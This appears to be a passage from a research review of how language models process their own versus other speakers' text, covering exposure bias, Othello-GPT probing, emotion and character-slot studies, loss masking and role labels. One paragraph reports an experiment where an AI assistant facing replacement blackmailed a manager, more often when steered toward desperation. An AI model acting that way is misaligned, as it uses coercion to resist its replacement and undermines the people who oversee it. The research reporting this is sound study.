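Douglas and colleagues also describe a related mistake about the future, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model trained on their games and asked to continue like a winner will therefore start with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet if it did start with a diamond, it would choose two more and win for certain. The model's first move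 reflects how random players would continue, even though the model itself will make the remaining moves.

Retraining a model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on the best strategy in a wide class of games. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, but their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily. They didn't test the method on full-scale language models.

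Experiments with larger models show a partial improvement. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes small Gemma 2 models that tended to repeat whichever action was frequent in their context. After reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, with rewards from the environment, the share of frequent actions fell from 70% to 35% in contexts with up to ten repetitions. The delusion argument predicts a drop, although language models also copy repeated text for reasons unrelated to hidden causes. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on slot-machine problems could match standard algorithms on average, but were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early and fail badly. So feedback can improve an agent's results without teaching it to weigh its own actions correctly.

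### Exposure bias

Researchers often discuss a different problem with self-generated text, exposure bias, which *SOAR* (2026) traces to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues. When a model writes, it has to continue from its own text, which contains kinds of mistakes that rarely appeared in training. It handles these unfamiliar contexts badly and makes more mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) adds that expert training examples present every earlier step as correct, so a model that makes an error is likely to keep reasoning from it.

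Exposure bias comes from imperfect prediction, because a perfect predictor's samples would have the same distribution as its training text. The delusion in the prize game occurs even in a model that predicts the recorded players perfectly, so a larger network or more recordings of the same kind won't remove it.

The same remedy can also affect the two problems differently. Scheduled sampling, one remedy for exposure bias, occasionally replaces a true token in the training text with one from the model. Suppose a recording reads "right, prize", and the trainer replaces "right" with the model's "left". The next target is still "prize". The model gets practice at continuing from its own moves, but it learns that the prize follows whatever it does.

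*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports exposure bias in a small model that had learned from the reasoning of larger models. When it continued its own text, its errors built up quickly, and it was more confident than its teacher in the tokens it had generated.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The models could see everything they needed to compute the sum. A model with a constant error rate of 1% per step would get through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, but the models' error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the models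 did worse on that turn than at the start, so the length of the text also had an effect.

The errors could have this effect because the context is unfamiliar, or because of another kind of hidden cause, the reliability of whoever is doing the sums. In human text, someone who has made ten mistakes is likely to make another, so a good predictor of that person should predict another mistake. Larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason at length before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes. Training might have taught them to discount their own past answers, or they might just have had room to check the sum again.

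### What the context reveals

The function is still the same in both uses, but a competent agent has reason to learn one that treats its own text differently from other people's. The context often makes it possible to tell them apart. If almost everything after an "assistant" label is sampled from the model, the label can serve as the "do" in the formula, and training can teach the network to treat the words after it as weaker evidence about the world. A base model has had no comparable reason to learn this, because all its training text came from outside the model and conditioning on it was correct.

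The label isn't a perfect guide, since people can also type into the assistant's turn. Suppose 10% of the moves in that turn come from a person who knows where the prize is. After "left", the best forecast that the prize is on the left is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The function has to give this figure in both cases, although the correct probability is 0.5 for a sampled move and 1 for a typed one. The function can do better if the text contains other clues to the move's origin.

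Assistant models do respond to such clues. G. and Lindsey had five of them read replies to the same 20 prompts, and each model's next-token distribution was narrower on its own replies than on the other four models' replies. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models from leading laboratories can sometimes identify text that someone else has put in their turn, but not reliably. Neither result shows that a model discounts its own words. A narrower distribution may be harmless when the model has settled on a topic, but the delusion would also produce one after an invented fact.

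Developers can reduce the problem without relying on the network by removing its earlier words from the context. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that errors and invented facts in a model's replies can spread to later turns. When they replaced all the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange, the answers were often about as good. Removing replies wouldn't suit a conversation in which the user keeps referring back to what the assistant wrote.

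Some models have learned to treat their own text differently from outside text, in a way that makes them worse at correcting it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often corrected an error in outside text but continued from the same error in their own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives the average "blind spot" as 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning. The benchmark's results suggest that this is partly because training examples contain too few corrections. When the researchers made a model continue its own faulty answer with a word such as "But" or "However", it often went on to fix the mistake.

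## Probing studies: the current speaker and the other speaker

To predict a conversation, a network has to keep track of what each participant knows, wants and feels. It could use one set of variables for the user and another for the Assistant, or one set for the current speaker and another for the other speaker. Probes can tell these two schemes apart. The clearest early results come from a board game, because researchers could calculate exactly which pieces belonged to which player after every move.

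### Mine and yours on an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square (the four central squares are full from the start). The model received only lists of squares, without the rules, the board or labels for the players, and learned to predict both players' moves.

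On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to label each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Linear probes mislabelled more than 20% of the squares at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of their own, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network tracked the board, but not along simple directions in its activations.

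*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the probe labels to "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

The 75% is roughly what a probe would score if it could detect the discs but not their colours. About 53% of the squares in the data from Li and colleagues are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on about 76% of the squares (53% + 47%/2).

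The relation between the two sets of labels explains why linear probes couldn't find the colours. Let s be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". The colour c, with +1 for black, is then

c = s × m

A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so it can't multiply s by m. A probe with an extra layer can approximate the multiplication, so it can recover the colours from a network that stores only s and m.

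To find out whether the network uses this information, both teams edited the activations. They took unfinished games and changed the owner of one disc in the activations, but not in the list of moves. Then they checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If there were N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. With no edit, the network averaged 2.72 errors over 1,000 cases. The method from Li and colleagues, which adjusts the activations step by step until the probe's output matches the edited board, cut this to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for the disc's square, and got 0.10.

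They also found attention heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. Because the players alternate, each head switches between odd and even moves at every step, so it handles Black's moves at one step and White's at the next.

The board code doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than it computes the full board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Even near the end, editing the board code changed the predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors on average.

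Later work suggests that these findings don't depend on one particular network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a network with four layers of one attention head each responds to such edits about as well as the original, which has eight layers of eight heads. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiments to larger language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and argues that they learn the board too. Researchers have also decoded boards from chess models, such as a 2024 model by Adam Karvonen. Barenholtz (2026) cites it alongside Othello-GPT in *World Properties without World Models*, a critique of decoding results discussed below. A relative code should be less convenient in chess, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, so no single rule covers "my pawn".

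### A code for a predictor with no side

The rules of Othello are the same for both colours. A move is legal if the square is empty and a straight line from it crosses one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. Othello-GPT has to predict the moves of both players. If it encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", one rule covers both players, whereas if it encoded them as black and white, it would need one rule for Black, the mirror image of that rule for White, and a switch between them.

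Suppose there is a black disc on D3. When Black is about to move, the network encodes the disc as "mine". After Black plays elsewhere, the network encodes it as "yours", although the disc itself has not changed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates this switch with two successive positions from a game.

"Mine" is the researchers' label and doesn't mean "belonging to Othello-GPT". The network has no side, because it predicts Black's and White's moves in turn. If it had predicted only Black's moves, "mine" and "black" would have meant the same thing, and no probe could have told the two codes apart. Assistant training is closer to that case, because the loss usually counts only one speaker's tokens.

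A language model may not encode feelings relative to the current speaker just because an Othello model encodes discs relative to the current player. Conversation differs from Othello in ways that could matter. A turn may last hundreds of tokens instead of one. Speakers also have moods and beliefs that persist and that other people react to, whereas the players in the training games moved at random and had no plans for the model to represent.

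### Whose emotion, on whose turn

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such a code in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant model made by Anthropic. They began with stories about a single character. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, under instructions never to use the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers then calculated a vector for each emotion e:

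v_e = (average activation in stories about e) − (average across all the emotions)

They took most of their measurements at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. To reduce noise, they also removed from each vector the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

Stories with one character can't separate the feelings of two speakers. For that, the researchers had a model write dialogues of 6 to 10 exchanges between a person and an AI assistant, and gave each of them a randomly chosen emotion. An excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. The researchers put these dialogues into chat format and sorted the activations both by whose turn the tokens were in and by whose emotion they were averaging over. Each emotion now had four vectors:

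| | The human's emotion | The Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens in the human's turn** | current speaker | other speaker |
| **Tokens in the Assistant's turn** | other speaker | current speaker |

If the network tracked emotions by name, the two vectors in each column would match, because the Assistant's melancholy would look the same whoever was speaking. If it tracked them by turn, the vectors in opposite corners would match. To compare vectors, the researchers used cosine similarity:

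cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The two current-speaker vectors, one for the human's melancholy during the human's turn and one for the Assistant's melancholy during the Assistant's turn, were very similar. The two other-speaker vectors were also very similar to each other, but the current-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular.

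Perpendicular directions let one token carry both speakers' moods without mixing them up. If u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1 and an activation vector is 2u + 5v, a probe along u reads 2 and a probe along v reads 5. On its own, the near-zero similarity is weak evidence of any special arrangement, because two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The match between opposite corners is much less likely to arise by chance. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that two emotions with similar current-speaker vectors tend to have similar other-speaker vectors. The network seems to represent the same relations among emotions twice, along different directions.

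The researchers then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". In one version, they gave the network the bare dialogue. In another, the Assistant told the whole dialogue as a story at a user's request, putting both characters' lines in a single assistant turn. Both versions gave vectors very similar to the originals. The distinction therefore follows the character whose line the network is processing, even when the chat template assigns all the text to the Assistant.

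Sofroniew and colleagues call this a distinction between "self" and "other", where "self" means whoever is speaking at that point. While the network reads an angry user's message, the user is the "self". The result is evidence that the network distinguishes the current speaker from the other speaker, but it doesn't show that the network distinguishes itself from everyone else. The researchers also found no substantial set of emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant, which counts against one way the network could make that second distinction.

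Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed Assistant-specific representations. If the researchers built the dialogue vectors in the same way as the story vectors, subtracting the average across emotions would have removed anything constant throughout the Assistant's turns, including even a strong signal for "the Assistant is speaking". Small differences could also remain despite a high similarity. When two vectors of the same length have a cosine of 0.9, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has 44% of its length. The features in *Many Are My Names* that affected the Assistant but not story characters suggest that some properties are less evenly shared than emotions.

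The current-speaker vectors also track the emotion relevant to the words at hand, rather than keeping a lasting record of anyone's mood. The researchers wrote eight user messages whose emotions should differ from those of a sensible reply, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.11). The values at the colon predicted the reply's emotions better (r = 0.87) than the values at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

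The researchers trained a different probe to look for a lasting mood, using dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the network may retrieve a character's mood through attention when needed, rather than maintain it continuously. In sentences about two people with different feelings, a later word such as "her" reactivated the emotion of the person it referred to, mostly in the later layers.

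### A slot for the previous character

Outside researchers can't inspect the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so evidence from open models is especially useful. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how the open model Qwen3-32B keeps track of several characters. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters in turn. Each description takes four sentences and implies one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They recorded the model's activations at the full stop of every sentence.

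At each full stop, their probe had to name the trait of every character described so far. It contains several linear classifiers, which they call slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets. For character e at position t, the predicted probabilities are

p_{e,t} = softmax( Σ_k α_{e,t,k} W_kᵀ h_t )

Here h_t is the activation vector, W_k holds the weights of slot k, and the α values are the router's weights, which are positive and add up to 1. No slot has a preassigned role. One slot is enough if the network encodes a trait the same way wherever it appears, but the probe needs at least two if the network encodes Alice's patience differently during her own description than during Bob's.

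With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. A second slot raised this to 47.0%, a third to 54.2% and a fourth to 56.3%. The routers used one slot for the character under description and another for the character just before. The weights of these two slots were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), much like the two sets of emotion vectors in Claude. Unlike Claude's two sets, the two slots had only weakly similar relations between traits (r = 0.34), so Qwen doesn't seem to have two copies of one map. The studies used different models, properties and methods, any of which could account for the difference.

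Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the experiment with conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing a character. They found the same two slots, plus a third that held characters the current speaker had described in earlier turns. The third slot switched between the user's characters and the assistant's as the speaker changed, and no slot was permanently assigned to either of them.

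In a strictly alternating conversation, two characters described by the same speaker are always an even number of places apart, so this slot might encode distance rather than the speaker. Bogdan and Lindsey didn't see such a slot when the user described all eight characters, which suggests that the change of speaker matters. The comparison is imperfect because they gave the probe four slots in that experiment and five in the conversation.

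Bogdan and Lindsey also tested whether the model treats information about the speakers themselves differently. The assistant described itself in one turn ("I wake at dawn without alarms"), and the user did so in another. The probe read these traits from the same slots as the traits of invented characters, with about the same accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct didn't treat self-descriptions differently either. The only asymmetry was that traits from the user's descriptions stayed readable slightly longer than traits from the assistant's. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that assistant training might have caused this, since a reply usually depends more on the user's message than the other way round.

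The two main slots appeared in every model examined, but the additional ones did not. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had only the main two, and Llama organised its additional slots differently from Qwen. The distinction between current and previous therefore looks more general than the slot for the same speaker's earlier characters.

A network can store information in a slot without being able to use it for every purpose. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this by patching, which means copying activations from a run on one text into a run on another. In a list where Bob comes after Alice, they replaced the activations on Bob's sentence with those from a list where he comes after Carol, and patched David's sentence so that he seemed to follow Alice. When the model was then asked who came after Alice, its answer shifted towards "David". But when it was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, patching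 Bob's sentence to change the previous character's trait had almost no effect, and the model used Alice's own sentence to answer.

So the previous-character slot helps the model relate neighbours, but the model doesn't use it for simple facts about one of them. Newer models may be less restricted. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push the model to represent two people's actions at a single word. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about these sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly.

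This study supports the emotion result but does not replicate it, because its slots hold the traits of described characters, most of whom never speak. A direct replication would need activations from open models processing dialogues in which two speakers' emotions vary independently.

### What word associations can explain

All of these studies read properties from activations, and Barenholtz questions how much such readings reveal. The critique uses static word vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented a story by averaging the vectors of all its words, which discards their order. If a probe can read an emotion from this average, a probe's success on a language model's activations doesn't show that the model has done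 anything more sophisticated.

Sofroniew and colleagues haven't released their original stories, so Barenholtz used a corpus by Foluso Ogunlana, who had run the same prompt on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It contains 709 usable stories about 12 emotions. Barenholtz built emotion vectors using the same method and tested them on stories about new topics. In 84% to 88% of pairs, depending on the set of word vectors, a story about the target emotion scored higher than a story about another emotion. When he used the vectors to classify stories among all 12 emotions, accuracy was 41% to 51%, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing.

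Sofroniew and colleagues banned the emotion word from the stories so that the vectors would capture the concept and not just the word. Averaged word vectors pass this test too, because the ban leaves related vocabulary in place. One story about desperation, for instance, features a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested. Barenholtz also removed every comment with an emotion word or a synonym from a set of human-written Reddit comments, and the score fell by only about one percentage point.

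The criticism therefore applies to the claim that if a probe can read an emotion on new topics and in text that doesn't use the word for it, the network must represent the concept of that emotion. The criticism doesn't show that Claude represents emotions only as word associations. Barenholtz says the language models' remaining advantages could reflect either richer associations or something of a different kind.

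Barenholtz didn't test the geometry of speakers, and couldn't have with a corpus whose only dialogues are emotionally neutral. But word associations might explain part of the pattern. A melancholy person and a melancholy assistant use similar words, so averaging the word vectors in their turns would give similar results. A person or assistant talking to a melancholy partner tends to use comforting words, so the averages for their turns would also be similar to each other, but would point in a different direction. Sofroniew and colleagues note that the other-speaker vectors seem to include some of the current speaker's reaction. Averaging static word vectors over each turn of their dialogues would be an easy way to find out how much of the pattern comes from vocabulary.

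This objection applies less to the slot study, whose descriptions came from a pool of prepared texts. The words about Bob aren't a reply to the words about Alice, so if a probe can read Alice's trait at the end of a sentence about Bob, the network must have carried the information forward. Disc ownership in Othello would also be hard to read from an average of the moves, because the average discards their order, which determines who played each move.

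Averaged word vectors can't answer the question for texts in which the wording hardly changes. In one example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user cheerfully reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the higher dose, even on some of the user's cheerful words, so the vectors don't always follow the current speaker's feelings.

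The criticism also doesn't apply to steering, which tests how a direction affects the model's output. Sofroniew and colleagues steered an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the assistant blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers added the "desperate" vector, scaled to 5% of the length of a typical activation vector, and fell to zero when they subtracted it.

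These experiments used the vectors from the single-character stories, which resemble the current-speaker set much more than the other-speaker set. The results are evidence that the model uses its representation of the current speaker's emotion when the Assistant is speaking. To test whether it uses the same representation to predict other people, researchers could add the "desperate" vector while the model writes a user's message and see whether the message becomes desperate.

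## What chat templates and assistant training change

Unlike pretraining, assistant training singles out one speaker through the template's labels, the loss and the reward. The network could develop separate mechanisms for the assistant, or it could reuse the ones it already has for predicting speakers in general, with different settings for the assistant.

### A label the network can branch on

A role token is an input, so the network can make its computation depend on it. For example, an attention head could find the latest role token and write a number r into the vector at each position, +1 in the assistant's turn and −1 in the user's. A unit in a later layer could then compute

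output = max(0, x + 5r − 5)

where x is some quantity between 0 and 10, such as how strongly the conversation calls for an apology. In the assistant's turn the last two terms cancel, and the output is x. In the user's turn they add up to −10, and the output is zero. If later layers turn this output into apologetic words, the assistant apologises and the user doesn't.

A base model can do the same with "Ann:" and "Bob:", but what it learns about the words after "Bob" has to cover every Bob in its training text. The word "assistant", in the template's fixed format, introduces the same character in every training conversation, so training can attach specific habits to it. Some earlier dialogue models did this more directly. They learned a vector for each speaker, called a speaker embedding, and combined it with the words of that speaker's turn. Models also infer who is speaking from the content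 and style of the text, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026).

Much of an assistant's behaviour disappears without the chat template. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model continued the sentence as if it were a line in the data file of a programming notebook, much as a base model might, rather than writing a poem.

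### What the loss mask leaves out

In supervised training, developers usually multiply each token's loss by a mask m_t, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others:

L(θ) = − Σ_t m_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

*Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) uses a loss of this form for a model that works with images and calls tools, and masks both the user's words and the tools' results. Suppose a user asks "Tea or coffee?" and the example reply is "Coffee please". With a simplified template and one token per word, the network makes these predictions:

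| Token just read | Actual next token | Probability | −log p | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| user | Tea | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Tea | or | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| or | coffee? | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| coffee? | assistant | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 |
| assistant | Coffee | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Coffee | please | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| please | end of turn | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 |

In pretraining, all seven predictions would count, and the losses would add up to 10.01. With the mask, only the last three count, and they add up to 2.30. Training adjusts the network in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each number in the network. For the score z_i of a vocabulary entry i, the gradient is

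∂L/∂z_i = m (p_i − y_i)

where m is the mask for the actual next token, and y_i is 1 if i is that token and 0 otherwise. At "assistant", the gradient for "Coffee" is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so a training step raises that score. At "or", the gradient is zero for every word in the vocabulary, however poor the forecast.

Training still changes how the network processes the user's words, despite the mask. To predict "Coffee", the network uses attention to draw on vectors it computed at "Tea", "or" and "coffee?". The error in that prediction passes back through the same attention connections, and training changes those vectors to make them more useful for the reply. Only the last layer's output at the user's tokens gets no gradient, because no later position uses it. Pretraining shaped the vector at "or" to help predict the user's next word as well as everything after it, whereas masked training shapes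 it only to help predict the reply.

The network also uses the same weights to predict both speakers, so training on the assistant's words can change its predictions of the user's. If training makes "Certainly" more likely as the first word of a reply, it may do the same for the first word of a user's question. The network could confine the change to the assistant's turn with a switch like the one above, but the masked loss gives it no training signal to do so, because it excludes errors in predicting the user's words.

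Some effects of assistant training show up outside the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, without chat formatting, and the model changed the subject every time. They also found that an assistant model's preferences can affect how it continues a user's message.

Developers now exclude more than the user's words from the training loss. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) trains a model on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use. It keeps the tools' outputs in the context but computes no loss on them. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) treats each user request and the work that follows it as one training example. The loss includes the assistant's reasoning, its tool calls and the token that ends its reply, while its earlier messages, like the user's, serve only as context.

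*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns that a model trained to predict tool results will learn to invent them. Instead of calling a tool and reading the answer, a web agent might make up the contents of a page or a message confirming an order. The loss would keep falling, so nothing would alert the developers. But a model that can predict a result will fabricate one only if it also continues past the point where it should stop and let the software run the tool, and developers can train stopping separately.

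The mask also conflicts with part of the advice from Ortega and colleagues, that an agent should learn by forecasting the results of its actions. Under the mask, a model is trained only to respond to results already in its context, not to forecast them.

### Keeping the loss on the user's words

Developers can also leave the user's words in the loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, excluding only the template's own tokens. For each of their seven main training datasets, this raised the average score on 18 standard language tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points compared with the usual mask. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the model's win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% in the best case and hardly changed with another dataset.

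The method helped most when the instructions were long and the replies short, or when there were few training examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. A model can quickly memorise a small number of reply tokens, and training on the user's tokens as well gives it more to learn. Consistent with this, their models had a higher loss on the training data and a lower loss on new data. They recommend the method mainly for small datasets, not as a general replacement for the mask.

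The mask can also take values between 0 and 1. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) trained models on data with short replies and varied the weight of the user's tokens. Weights from 0.01 to 0.5 worked better for multiple-choice questions and short answers, while weights near 1 worked better for long answers. OpenAI had recently removed this setting from its service for customising models.

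Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights of both speakers:

L = −(1/N) [ λ_p Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λ_r Σ log p(response tokens) ]

N is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. The usual mask sets λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1, while pretraining sets both to 1. The 525 training runs covered every combination in steps of 0.2, except both zero, on five base models and three datasets. The best combination for each model and dataset beat the usual mask by 6.55% on average, and the usual mask was never the best.

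This is weaker evidence against the mask than it seems. If the weights made no difference, each of the 35 combinations would have a 1 in 35 chance of coming first, and the usual mask would come first in none of the 15 comparisons about 65% of the time. The best of 35 noisy scores also tends to beat any fixed choice by luck, although luck seems unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as 20% for one Mistral model.

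Chatterjee and colleagues also report that the user's words should get more weight when replies are long relative to prompts, which contradicts both earlier papers. But their evidence is a correlation of 0.5 across only three datasets, and half of all possible orderings of three items would give a correlation at least that high.

The same experiments give some evidence about whether predicting the user and writing replies share machinery. Training a base model with loss only on the user's words often made it better at following instructions. With the largest dataset, scores rose on four of the five benchmarks. Learning to predict users therefore seems to improve the assistant's answers, though part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format and topics of the prompts.

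Training only on replies made the models worse at predicting prompts. When Chatterjee and colleagues measured this on conversations from the training data, the probability of the replies mostly stayed about the same, while the probability of the prompts fell. This could happen in a shared network if nothing corrected its predictions of users, or in a network that had begun to handle the two speakers separately. The difference between the two probabilities doesn't show which explanation is right either, because base models already give replies a higher probability than prompts. Replies are easier to predict because the question narrows the possibilities, whereas an opening question can be about anything.

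### From likelihood to reward

In supervised training, people or other models usually write the assistant's turns, and the model learns to predict them the same way it earlier learned to predict Bob. Reinforcement learning is the first training stage in which the model routinely writes the assistant's turns itself.

The simplest form of reinforcement learning follows the gradient

∇J = E[ A Σ_t m_t ∇ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ]

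where J is the average reward, the sum runs over a sampled conversation, and A is the amount by which its score exceeds the average. If A is positive, training makes the sampled words more likely. If A is negative, it makes them less likely. The mask is still there. *InfoPO* (2026), which trains agents to act over several turns of a conversation, excludes system prompts, user messages and formatting tokens. Its user messages include the environment's responses, so the mask in effect separates the agent's words from everything that happens to it.

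Reward also changes which probabilities are optimal. Suppose 60% of people who answer a question recommend tea and 40% recommend coffee. A model trained on their answers does best with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model is instead trained to maximize a score that gives tea 1 point and coffee 0.9, it does best by recommending tea every time.

Developers often limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities. If π_0(y) is the starting probability of reply y, R(y) its score and β the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is

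π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(R(y)/β)

With β = 0.1, the ratio of tea to coffee rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × e, or about 4.1, and the probability of tea is 0.80. With β = 0.01, that probability is above 0.9999. Neither probability is a forecast of what people would recommend. Training sets no such target for the model's forecasts of users' words, because it doesn't reward those words.

The model may still be predicting a character. The last formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting probability as the prior and exp(R/β) in place of the likelihood, so we can read the result as a prediction of a different adviser, one who prefers tea more strongly. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether "policy" or "prediction of a character" is the better description.

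### The same claim under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether role labels affect the behaviour of nine models. The problems were school arithmetic, puzzles about the order of five items, and multiple-choice logic questions. They inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into the model's reasoning, let the model continue for two turns, and kept only the problems in which it failed to correct the claim.

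Next, they asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any mistake. In the baseline, the false claim appeared only in the model's own thoughts. In the other conditions, an exact copy of it also appeared as a user message, as the response of a calculator tool, or inside a "memory" block in a system message. (In a further condition, the user's copy began with "Wait".) Another model then judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim. Each combination of model and problem type had 30 problems. These are some of the rates of explicit correction:

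| Model and problem type | Own thoughts only | User message | Tool response | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

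At least one new label raised the rate by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons. In those 10, the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two, including gpt-oss-20B, already had high baselines.

The new conditions repeat the claim, and the repetition might have drawn attention to it. To check this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in Qwen's own thoughts instead. The correction rate rose only from 17% to 23%, which could easily be chance. One prompt telling Qwen to distrust its earlier thoughts also gave 23%, and two others lowered the rate.

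The label therefore matters, but the role token may not be the main reason. Qwen corrected the claim 40% of the time when it was surrounded by plain markup with no role label, close to the 43% for a user message or a tool response. Replacing the "memory" tag in the system message with a meaningless one lowered the rate from 70% to 30%. The role token was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the tag. For Qwen, much of the effect seems to depend on separating the claim from the surrounding reasoning and describing it as something that may need checking.

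Llama's results are better evidence that the role token itself has an effect. Llama corrected the arithmetic claim 60% of the time in a user message but only 3% of the time in a tool response, though both were separate messages with identical contents. This difference might still arise because Llama treats calculator output in particular as reliable. Chen and colleagues also warn that templates implement the tool role in different ways. Gemma-3's template, for example, has no tool role and dropped the message.

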